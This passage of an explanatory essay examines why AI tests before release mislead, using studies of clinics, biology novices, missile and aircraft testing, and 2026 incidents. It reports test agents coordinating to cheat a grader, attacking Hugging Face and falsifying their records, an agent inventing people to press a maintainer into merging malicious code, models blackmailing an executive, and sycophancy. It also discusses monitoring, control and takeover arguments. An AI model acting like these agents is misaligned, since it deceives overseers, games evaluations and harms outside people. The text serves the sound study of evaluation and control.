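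Adding the facts raised the safety score for the most vulnerable clients from about 3 to almost 4 on the seven-point scale. The same advice still scored about a point higher when the grader knew nothing about the client. The answers themselves changed in this experiment, unlike in the rescoring, because the models had more information. Neither experiment involved people using the advice, so both are weaker evidence about what real people would do than the Oxford study is.

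### Novices in a biology laboratory

Studies of users also bear on the most feared misuse of AI, helping a novice make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it along with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were turned off.

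The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The study did not find an effect, but this is not evidence that there was none.

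The trial was uninformative on this point because the work was harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The team also combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is less convincing than a planned one because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

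The models were least useful when their answers were wrong or the work was physical. They often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than text. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

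Novices gained much more from models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy on the computer tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. But the tasks in the studies also differed in many other ways, so comparing the results can't show how much of the gap is due to the physical work.

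Unlike the software experiments, Hong and colleagues' trial compared people with and without access to models. Both groups had the same laboratory and internet access, so the trial estimates the marginal risk of the models in that setting. It doesn't show how much the risk would change in another setting. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials that the trial supplied, but might also have more than eight weeks, more skill with chatbots, or better models than those of mid-2025. The trial may therefore be a poor estimate of the worst case for setting a capability threshold.

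### Clinics and the people who work in them

Before language models became popular, hospitals already had evidence that laboratory scores can mislead. In 2018 and 2019, Google tried out software in eleven Thai clinics to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The software had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests, but in the first six months of use, nurses gave it 1,838 images and it rejected 21% as too poor to assess.

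Most of the clinics had no room they could properly darken, so many photographs were dim or blurred. The software's rejection of these photographs was a safeguard, since a guess could have missed a disease. But the procedure was to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere, and some of them couldn't easily travel or take another day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs they thought were readable. Slow internet also caused delays. One clinic expected to screen 200 patients in a day but managed only 100 because the connection failed for two hours.

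This study shows that the laboratory score poorly predicted how well the service would work. Its strength is that the researchers watched the nurses at work and could see why images failed, which a test on stored photographs would not have revealed. But they didn't compare, say, dark rooms with bright ones, so the study doesn't measure how much each problem contributed. It also doesn't show that patients went blind as a result.

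Using AI may also change how people perform when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland began using AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

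In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, that rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were looking less carefully without it. If so, the AI affected patients whose examinations didn't involve it, and no test of the AI's accuracy could have detected this.

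But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. The doctors might have missed more adenomas because they were tired. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

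The examinations that did use AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, still a lower rate than before they had AI. If relying on the AI were the only change, doctors should have done at least as well with its help as they had before. A heavier workload, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for could explain why both rates were lower.

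Many randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. But if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some of that difference may come from poorer performance in the comparison group, and the benefit would be smaller than the trials suggest. A better test of this effect would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, keep their workloads similar, and then compare how well both groups do without AI.

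## What follows when AI agents can change their surroundings

In the studies of clinics and scaffolds, people chose the model's surroundings, which mostly stayed the same while it worked. An *AI agent*, a model that pursues a goal through a scaffold, can change some of its surroundings itself. It might obtain a password, recruit other agents or alter the logs that its supervisors read. So anyone who relies on a filter or a closed network to make a model safe has to consider whether the model could get around it.

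### Dangerous in any setting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most extreme version of this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so a very capable system would probably end up with aims that nobody chose. It would try to get more computers, more money and less interference, because these make almost any aim easier to achieve. If it were much better than people at planning and persuasion, it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

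If they are right, it hardly matters where anyone runs the system, because it could adapt to cause harm in any setting. Philosophers could still say that the danger depends on the setting as well as the system, but this would not help the people at risk.

The argument is almost true by definition if "capable enough" means able to overcome any barrier. The real disagreement is about whether anyone will build such a system and whether people can strengthen the barriers first. "Any setting" is also too strong if read literally, because weights on an unplugged drive do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of settings in which someone runs the system to get work out of it, and they conclude that nobody should build it. Their argument also depends on their premise about the system's aims, because an equally capable system that shared its operators' aims would have much less reason to remove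 their safeguards.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker point, raised earlier about Korzekwa's laboratories, that an AI system's surroundings protect people less when the system can change those surroundings. This can be true even of a system that is far from superhuman.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the inference from capability to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A model may be able to write a perfect payment instruction, but it can't move money unless a bank connects it to the accounts and acts on what it writes. On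 this view, people and organisations grant power to AI systems, and can do so slowly, check how it is used, and take it back.

Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argued that AI's benefits and risks come from deployment rather than development, which gives people many chances to intervene. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that their policy advice may be right but rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

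Agents complicate the distinction because they can gain power that nobody gave them. The formula for expected harm held the setting fixed, but an agent's output at one step can change the setting for the next. Someone who judges at the start of a task that an agent can't do much damage may be wrong a few hours later. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes this point in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*. He recommends reassessing a long task, including whether it should continue, whenever the agent gains a new ability.

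The number of agents matters too. Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 per hour of finding some access it was not meant to have. A single agent working for ten hours has a chance of about 0.1%, which a cautious company might accept. But if the company runs 10,000 such agents for ten hours each, about ten will find it. If the agents can communicate, all 10,000 might soon have it, although their weights haven't changed and nobody has decided to give any of them more power.

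### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

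OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of text. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

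Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted the strings and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grading worked.

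The setting caused much of this behavior. According to an estimate that Wijk and colleagues cite, 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. All the agents used a shared software store, which gave them a place to meet, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally check for attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

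Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasises these gaps in monitoring and governance.

But the setting didn't make the agents attack anyone. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined under the same conditions because it judged the activity malicious. Very few agents refused, though, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

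About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. The 95% and 5% shares don't show which model was more inclined to attack, because they also depend on how many copies of each OpenAI had started. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10%) in a search for agents that had used the message board, so it was less common among the attackers than among the agents that knew of the board. This comparison suggests that Sol may have been less inclined to attack, but there could be another explanation, such as Sol's runs ending before the attack began.

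### Why resetting the surroundings didn't work

Signs of trouble appeared before the attack. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June agents gained full control of the software store, where they were also leaving one another messages. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, which OpenAI's security team investigated. The company dealt with the weakness that had given them control, switched to a fresh copy of the store without the messages, and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July agents were communicating again.

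Someone who thinks safety lies in the model can point out that OpenAI cleaned up the surroundings and the behaviour came back in about a day. This suggests that the models had a strong tendency to seek help from other agents, at least when they were stuck. However, OpenAI had restored most of the original setting along with the store. Like the earlier agents, the new ones had impossible tasks and could reach a system that thousands of others were using. The cleanup therefore removed one way to misbehave, which is a much weaker change than removing the reason for it.

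Wijk and colleagues also think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances at the test so that others could learn from the results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. A company that tested the same model one copy at a time could have measured its abilities correctly and still underestimated what 1,200 copies could do together.

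Some of the agents altered the records of their own work. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. The investigators found only small trials that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. A safeguard that depends on someone reading the records afterwards protects people only if the agent can't change those records.

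The investigators could not determine how much of the attack was due to the models and how much to the setting. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they could read what the agents had done but could not run the model again with, say, only solvable tasks.

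Another weakness is that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Popular accounts have made the attack sound stranger than it was. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) criticises one that described a series of secret AI civilisations. Marcus quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but thinks the lesson is to improve testing and containment. The agents' written reasoning matched what they went on to do, whether or not they had feelings or loyalties.

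### Tests that reached real targets

Other tests also went wrong that summer, for different reasons. Hexnode, a software company, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. An OpenAI model was taking part in an exercise to break into practice systems. The evaluation firm Irregular had supplied a misconfigured environment, and the model exploited a real website. The model may have followed its instructions exactly, but on the wrong target. If so, it contributed only its skill and the harm came from the setting, as in the accidents Leveson studies in which no part is faulty.

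Anthropic had disclosed something similar a few days earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The most informative case is in *Incident Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The report describes 122 runs of a test in which an agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

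AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The agents therefore had no need to break out of a closed environment, and AISI says that none tried. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and AISI's security staff discovered the problem only when their general monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

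Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why one agent chose to deceive them. AISI had never asked for deception, and some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. It is also unclear how well the agent understood that the people were real. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for part of a game may need clearer information, but knowingly deceiving a real person is a much worse tendency.

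In this case, people outside the test provided most of the protection. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. A busier maintainer might have approved the code, and then the same model in the same test would have done real damage.

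### Different models in the same test

AISI gave seven models the same kind of task under broadly similar conditions, so its results are better evidence about the models than the Hugging Face attack is. AISI reports the number of runs for two of the models, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
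| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing 17 actions with two exaggerates the difference, because many of the actions were steps in one effort by a single agent. Counting runs gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty.

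The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so the first agent had changed the conditions for their runs as well as its own. If all nine Mythos runs stemmed from the first, the comparison would be between one independent event in 43 runs and one in 35, which is almost no difference. The number of independent events among the nine is probably somewhere between one and nine.

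Even if the difference is real, the five models that stayed within the task may have been either less inclined to deceive people or less able to think of a deception and carry it out. The distinction matters to developers, since a model that behaves well only because it lacks skill may behave worse after an upgrade.

AISI later tested agents in a full simulation, where they could not reach real people. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task. OpenAI's classifiers were off during the tests.

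The percentages alone don't show whether the gap is due to chance, because they could come from hundreds of runs or from as few as 24 of Astra and 16 of Sol, which would be too few to tell. They also count completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill. However, someone deciding whether to give Astra access to a real network may care less about the reason for the rate than about the rate itself.

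### Can the barriers keep up?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which treats the summer's events as mainly a security problem. They say known methods of *AI control*, meaning security measures for agents that may misbehave, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They consider control an unsolved problem and expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. But they think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, the effort to give models better aims. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

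OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and it plans to improve both. The two explanations are compatible, because the weak network would have led to no harm if every agent had refused, as one did, and the agents would probably have stayed inside a properly closed network, judging by what they managed in July. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim is about which safeguard is easier to achieve. They have a good case for the systems of 2026, because engineers know how to restrict network access but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will refuse.

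Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, which Korzekwa had warned about in 2023. In May 2026, they had written in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The July attack showed that a developer's own tests can also do harm before organisations adopt it. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

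The mistake about precautions weakens their original argument most. Separating capability from power makes people safer only if those who grant the power are careful with it, and they often have reasons not to be. AISI gave its agents internet access because a realistic test seemed to need it, and had not reconsidered that decision as models improved. A business will have similar reasons to connect an agent to its email, files and payments. Each connection may be sensible on its own, but together they may give the agent a way to gain more power.

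Safeguards also differ in how easily an agent can affect them. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and an agent may be able to alter a log stored within its reach. But when Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials on 13 July, the remaining agents could do nothing useful about it, and some just noted that they had lost access. AISI now advises designing tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model choosing to respect its limits. This is good advice as long as some barriers remain out of the agent's reach. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently capable system would find a way past all of them, perhaps by persuading the people in charge, and the events of 2026 don't test that prediction.

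Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public early, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, because this gives society time to respond. They are right that the public reaction was strong. But the agents that altered their records were trying to fool an automated grader, at least according to their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of agents trying to fool people. The agents also left that reasoning untouched, although anyone with the full transcripts could read it. Their poor concealment is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have hidden their behaviour from people if they had tried.

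## Whether tests before release can stand in for use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted partly on a belief about how their test would be graded, so the test is doubtful evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Yet a developer that wants to know whether a system is safe before releasing it must rely mostly on tests. Sociologists had already studied this problem with missiles and aircraft, where it is simpler because the machines can't form beliefs about who is testing them.

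### Judging that a test resembles use

In *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked how the United States could know how accurate its nuclear missiles were when nobody had fired one in a war. Much of the evidence came from test flights between California and Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics could accept every test result and still doubt that the missiles would hit their targets, because slight differences in gravity along the Arctic route might push them off course. More flights to Kwajalein could not have resolved this doubt.

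Trevor Pinch generalised the point in 1993. To learn anything from a test, people have to judge that it resembles use in the ways that matter. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, and people can't tell from the test result which differences matter. A critic can therefore always dispute the judgement, though some critics will have much better grounds than others.

The critics of American missile defence had good grounds. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes flight tests in which an interceptor tried to hit a dummy warhead in space. The defenders typically knew in advance what the target was, when and from which direction it would come, and what decoys would accompany it. Most tests used decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead, or none. A hit showed that the interceptor could steer accurately, but a real attacker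 would choose decoys that were hard to distinguish.

The tests also had two conflicting purposes. Engineers wanted to learn from them, which required difficult tests that might fail. But politicians and the public treated each test as a demonstration of whether the system worked, so the agency in charge avoided difficult ones. AI developers face a similar temptation, since they also include safety test results in their product announcements.

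These arguments are hard to settle without experience of real use. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, notes that doubts about whether missile defence is feasible have lasted more than half a century. Full-scale tests cost around $100 million each, and nobody has used the system against a nuclear attack.

### Why aircraft are safer than tests can show

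Engineers can compare a passenger aircraft's test results with what happens in service. Boeing pressurised and depressurised part of a 737's fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles it expected in the aircraft's lifetime, and found no major cracks. In April 1988 a large section of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why the test missed the danger. Boeing tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent much of its life in warm, salty air, and the metal sheets of its fuselage were badly bonded. Salt water seeped between them, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one. Engineers had thought that metal fatigue depended on the number of flights, so they tested for that. Because the test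 relied on the same theory as the design, repeating it would have produced the same reassuring result.

Even a simple test depends on judgements that experts dispute. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, testers fire dead birds into it at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. According to *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), America's Federal Aviation Administration says the slower speed is harsher on the engine because of how the blades slice the bird, but an association of airline pilots doubts this.

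In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from the accident record that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing alone could not establish this. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

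Downer attributes the achievement to decades of learning from service. Manufacturers investigated each failure and near miss to find what their tests and theories had overlooked. They also changed their designs slowly and gave up attractive innovations, so that what they had learned about one aircraft still applied to the next. A service record comes from the ordinary flights passengers care about, so it requires less guesswork than a test about how closely the evidence matches real use. But it covers only the conditions in which people have used the aircraft. Before 1988, for example, the 737's record contained little about what many years of salt air would do to a badly bonded fuselage.

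AI developers can run tests far more cheaply than Boeing can. Three million test conversations without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million, but only for conversations like those in the test. Developers also replace their models too quickly to build up a long record of use. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the same year, and how much of the first model's record applies to the second depends on a judgement about how similar they are.

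### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft fuselage, a language model can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A language model doesn't have to be programmed to recognise tests. It can learn what they look like from its training data, and artificial scenarios are often easy to recognise, for example when the first email the model opens contains evidence of a crime.

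For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

Recognising a test affects safety only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic found signs of this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was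 real or a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

This comparison doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail. The researchers didn't control whether Opus 4 called the scenario real as it reasoned, so whatever inclined it towards blackmail may also have inclined it to call the scenario real. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provides better evidence. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers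 increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

Tests before release could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Suppose that the difference Anthropic found is causal, so that a model attempts blackmail in 6.5% of runs when it believes it is being tested and 55.1% when it believes the situation is real. Suppose also, using invented shares, that it believes it is being tested in 80% of laboratory runs but only 5% of real ones. It would attempt blackmail in 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%, of laboratory runs, and in 0.05 × 6.5% + 0.95 × 55.1%, or about 53%, of real ones. The laboratory estimate would be too low by a factor of more than three, even with the same weights and the same scenario.

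By 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. In January 2026 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. The model frequently remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

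Making tests more realistic should help, but it can be dangerous, as the AI Security Institute found when it gave its agents real internet access. A convincing simulation is safer, although a model that has learned to suspect simulations may also suspect that real situations are simulated. It might then blackmail a real executive because it assumes he is fictional.

### The flattery that OpenAI's tests missed

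Tests can also fail without evaluation awareness, because nobody thought to measure what went wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had started flattering them. It praised bad ideas, validated people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release an update that made its model too flattering. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm this, and it released the update. Part of the cause was probably a new reward in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve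 of flattery, so the reward may have weakened the training that had kept flattery in check.

The trial with users was OpenAI's most realistic test because real people were actually using the chatbot. It still produced the wrong result because it measured approval. People approve of flattery, so their approval is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for them. Making a test more realistic therefore isn't enough if the testers record the wrong thing. Boeing made a similar mistake when it counted flights but didn't account for exposure to salt.

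OpenAI later said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. This is sensible, but it will sometimes delay a good model because of a hunch. The company also admitted it had underestimated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Knowing this beforehand would have given it a good reason to test for flattery.

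### Asking what matters in a setting

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that an organisation find out how it will use a system before choosing tests. Their method, *context specification*, is to ask the people who will use, oversee or be affected by the system what matters to them, and to turn their answers into things that someone can observe.

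In one example, a publicly owned railway with 1,000 employees wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. These posts are critical to safety, and the railway recruits for them under time pressure. A vendor's tests might show how accurately the tool ranks applicants, but the railway's managers and staff have other worries, such as whether the tool will create extra work, whether recruiters will lose their skills, and whether the blame for a bad appointment will shift to junior staff.

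The evaluators then describe how the tool could lead to each outcome. For instance, recruiters might rely on it too much because it puts certain applications at the top of the list and they are too busy to read the rest. The evaluators could then measure, for example, how often a recruiter interviews someone from the bottom half. They also distinguish between what they can learn from the tool's outputs alone and what they can learn only by watching people use it. The drop in performance when members of the public consulted medical chatbots is an example of the second kind, because it could not be seen in the models' own answers. The evaluators record the results in a document called a Context Brief, along with what nobody yet knows.

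Weidinger and colleagues give evaluators three general layers to examine, while Holmes and colleagues have them ask what could go wrong in one particular place. The railway can ask this for itself, but OpenAI could have asked it only about common and risky uses of ChatGPT, such as personal advice.

A Context Brief is also limited by what people can foresee. Holmes and colleagues recommend asking about informal workarounds and time pressure, which written procedures leave out. But in 1988 most aircraft engineers would not have listed salt water between badly bonded sheets as a risk. The railway example is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that organisations that write such briefs make better decisions.

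### Releasing a system gradually

If tests can't reveal every danger, a developer can release a system to a few people first, watch what happens, and release it more widely only if the results are good. This is roughly how drug companies run clinical trials. Releasing in stages makes early use the test, which removes much of the doubt about whether the test resembles use.

The rarer a harm is, the more users a trial release needs to reveal it. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. In a month-long trial with 10,000 users, the chance of even one case is about 10%. The company would need about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and it would also have to recognise that the chatbot caused the harm. If it then released the chatbot to 100 million people, about 1,000 would be seriously harmed each month.

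Gradual release therefore works best for harms that are fairly common, quick to appear and easy to recognise. If doctors slowly lose a skill because they rely on AI, a trial of a few weeks will probably miss it. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be more confident with technology than a lonely fifteen-year-old who starts using it later. Gradual release also isn't an option for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

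Putting a system into use doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. In 2002 the American government decided to deploy its missile defence early, partly on the grounds that engineers would learn by doing. Spinardi found that deployment hindered learning instead. Failures became more embarrassing once the system was officially in service, and after several of them the tests became easier. A company that has announced a successful launch may likewise be reluctant to look hard for evidence of problems.

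Airlines learned from planes in service because manufacturers investigated failures, despite the expense, and accepted findings that they were at fault. Downer worries that Boeing has lost some of this discipline. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to fit the bolts. Ordinary inspections should have caught this mistake, unlike the obscure failures that show up only in service.

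### A small safety case

A safety case makes explicit the judgement about how closely tests resemble use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim applies to a stated use in a stated setting, so a safety case never shows that a model is safe in general.

At the clinic where a nurse walks through the waiting room every half hour, managers might claim that the AI assistant will cause serious harm to no more than one patient in 10,000 by wrongly rating them "routine". The table lists the premises they would need, with invented numbers.

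| Premise | Evidence at the first clinic | At the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly rates at most one patient in 1,000 as routine | Its ratings of the clinic's past patients | Probably true if the patients are similar |
| Staff notice at least 95% of these patients before serious harm occurs | Observation of the nurse's rounds | False, because routine patients go home |
| The assistant in use is the version that the clinic tested | The supplier's contract and update records | Depends on the second clinic's contract |

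If one patient in 1,000 gets a wrong rating and staff miss at most 5% of those patients, at most one patient in 20,000 comes to harm, which is half the limit. At the second clinic, staff miss more than 5%, so up to one patient in 1,000 could come to harm, ten times the limit. For a clinic with 5,000 patients a year, the upper estimate rises from one harmed patient every four years to five every year.

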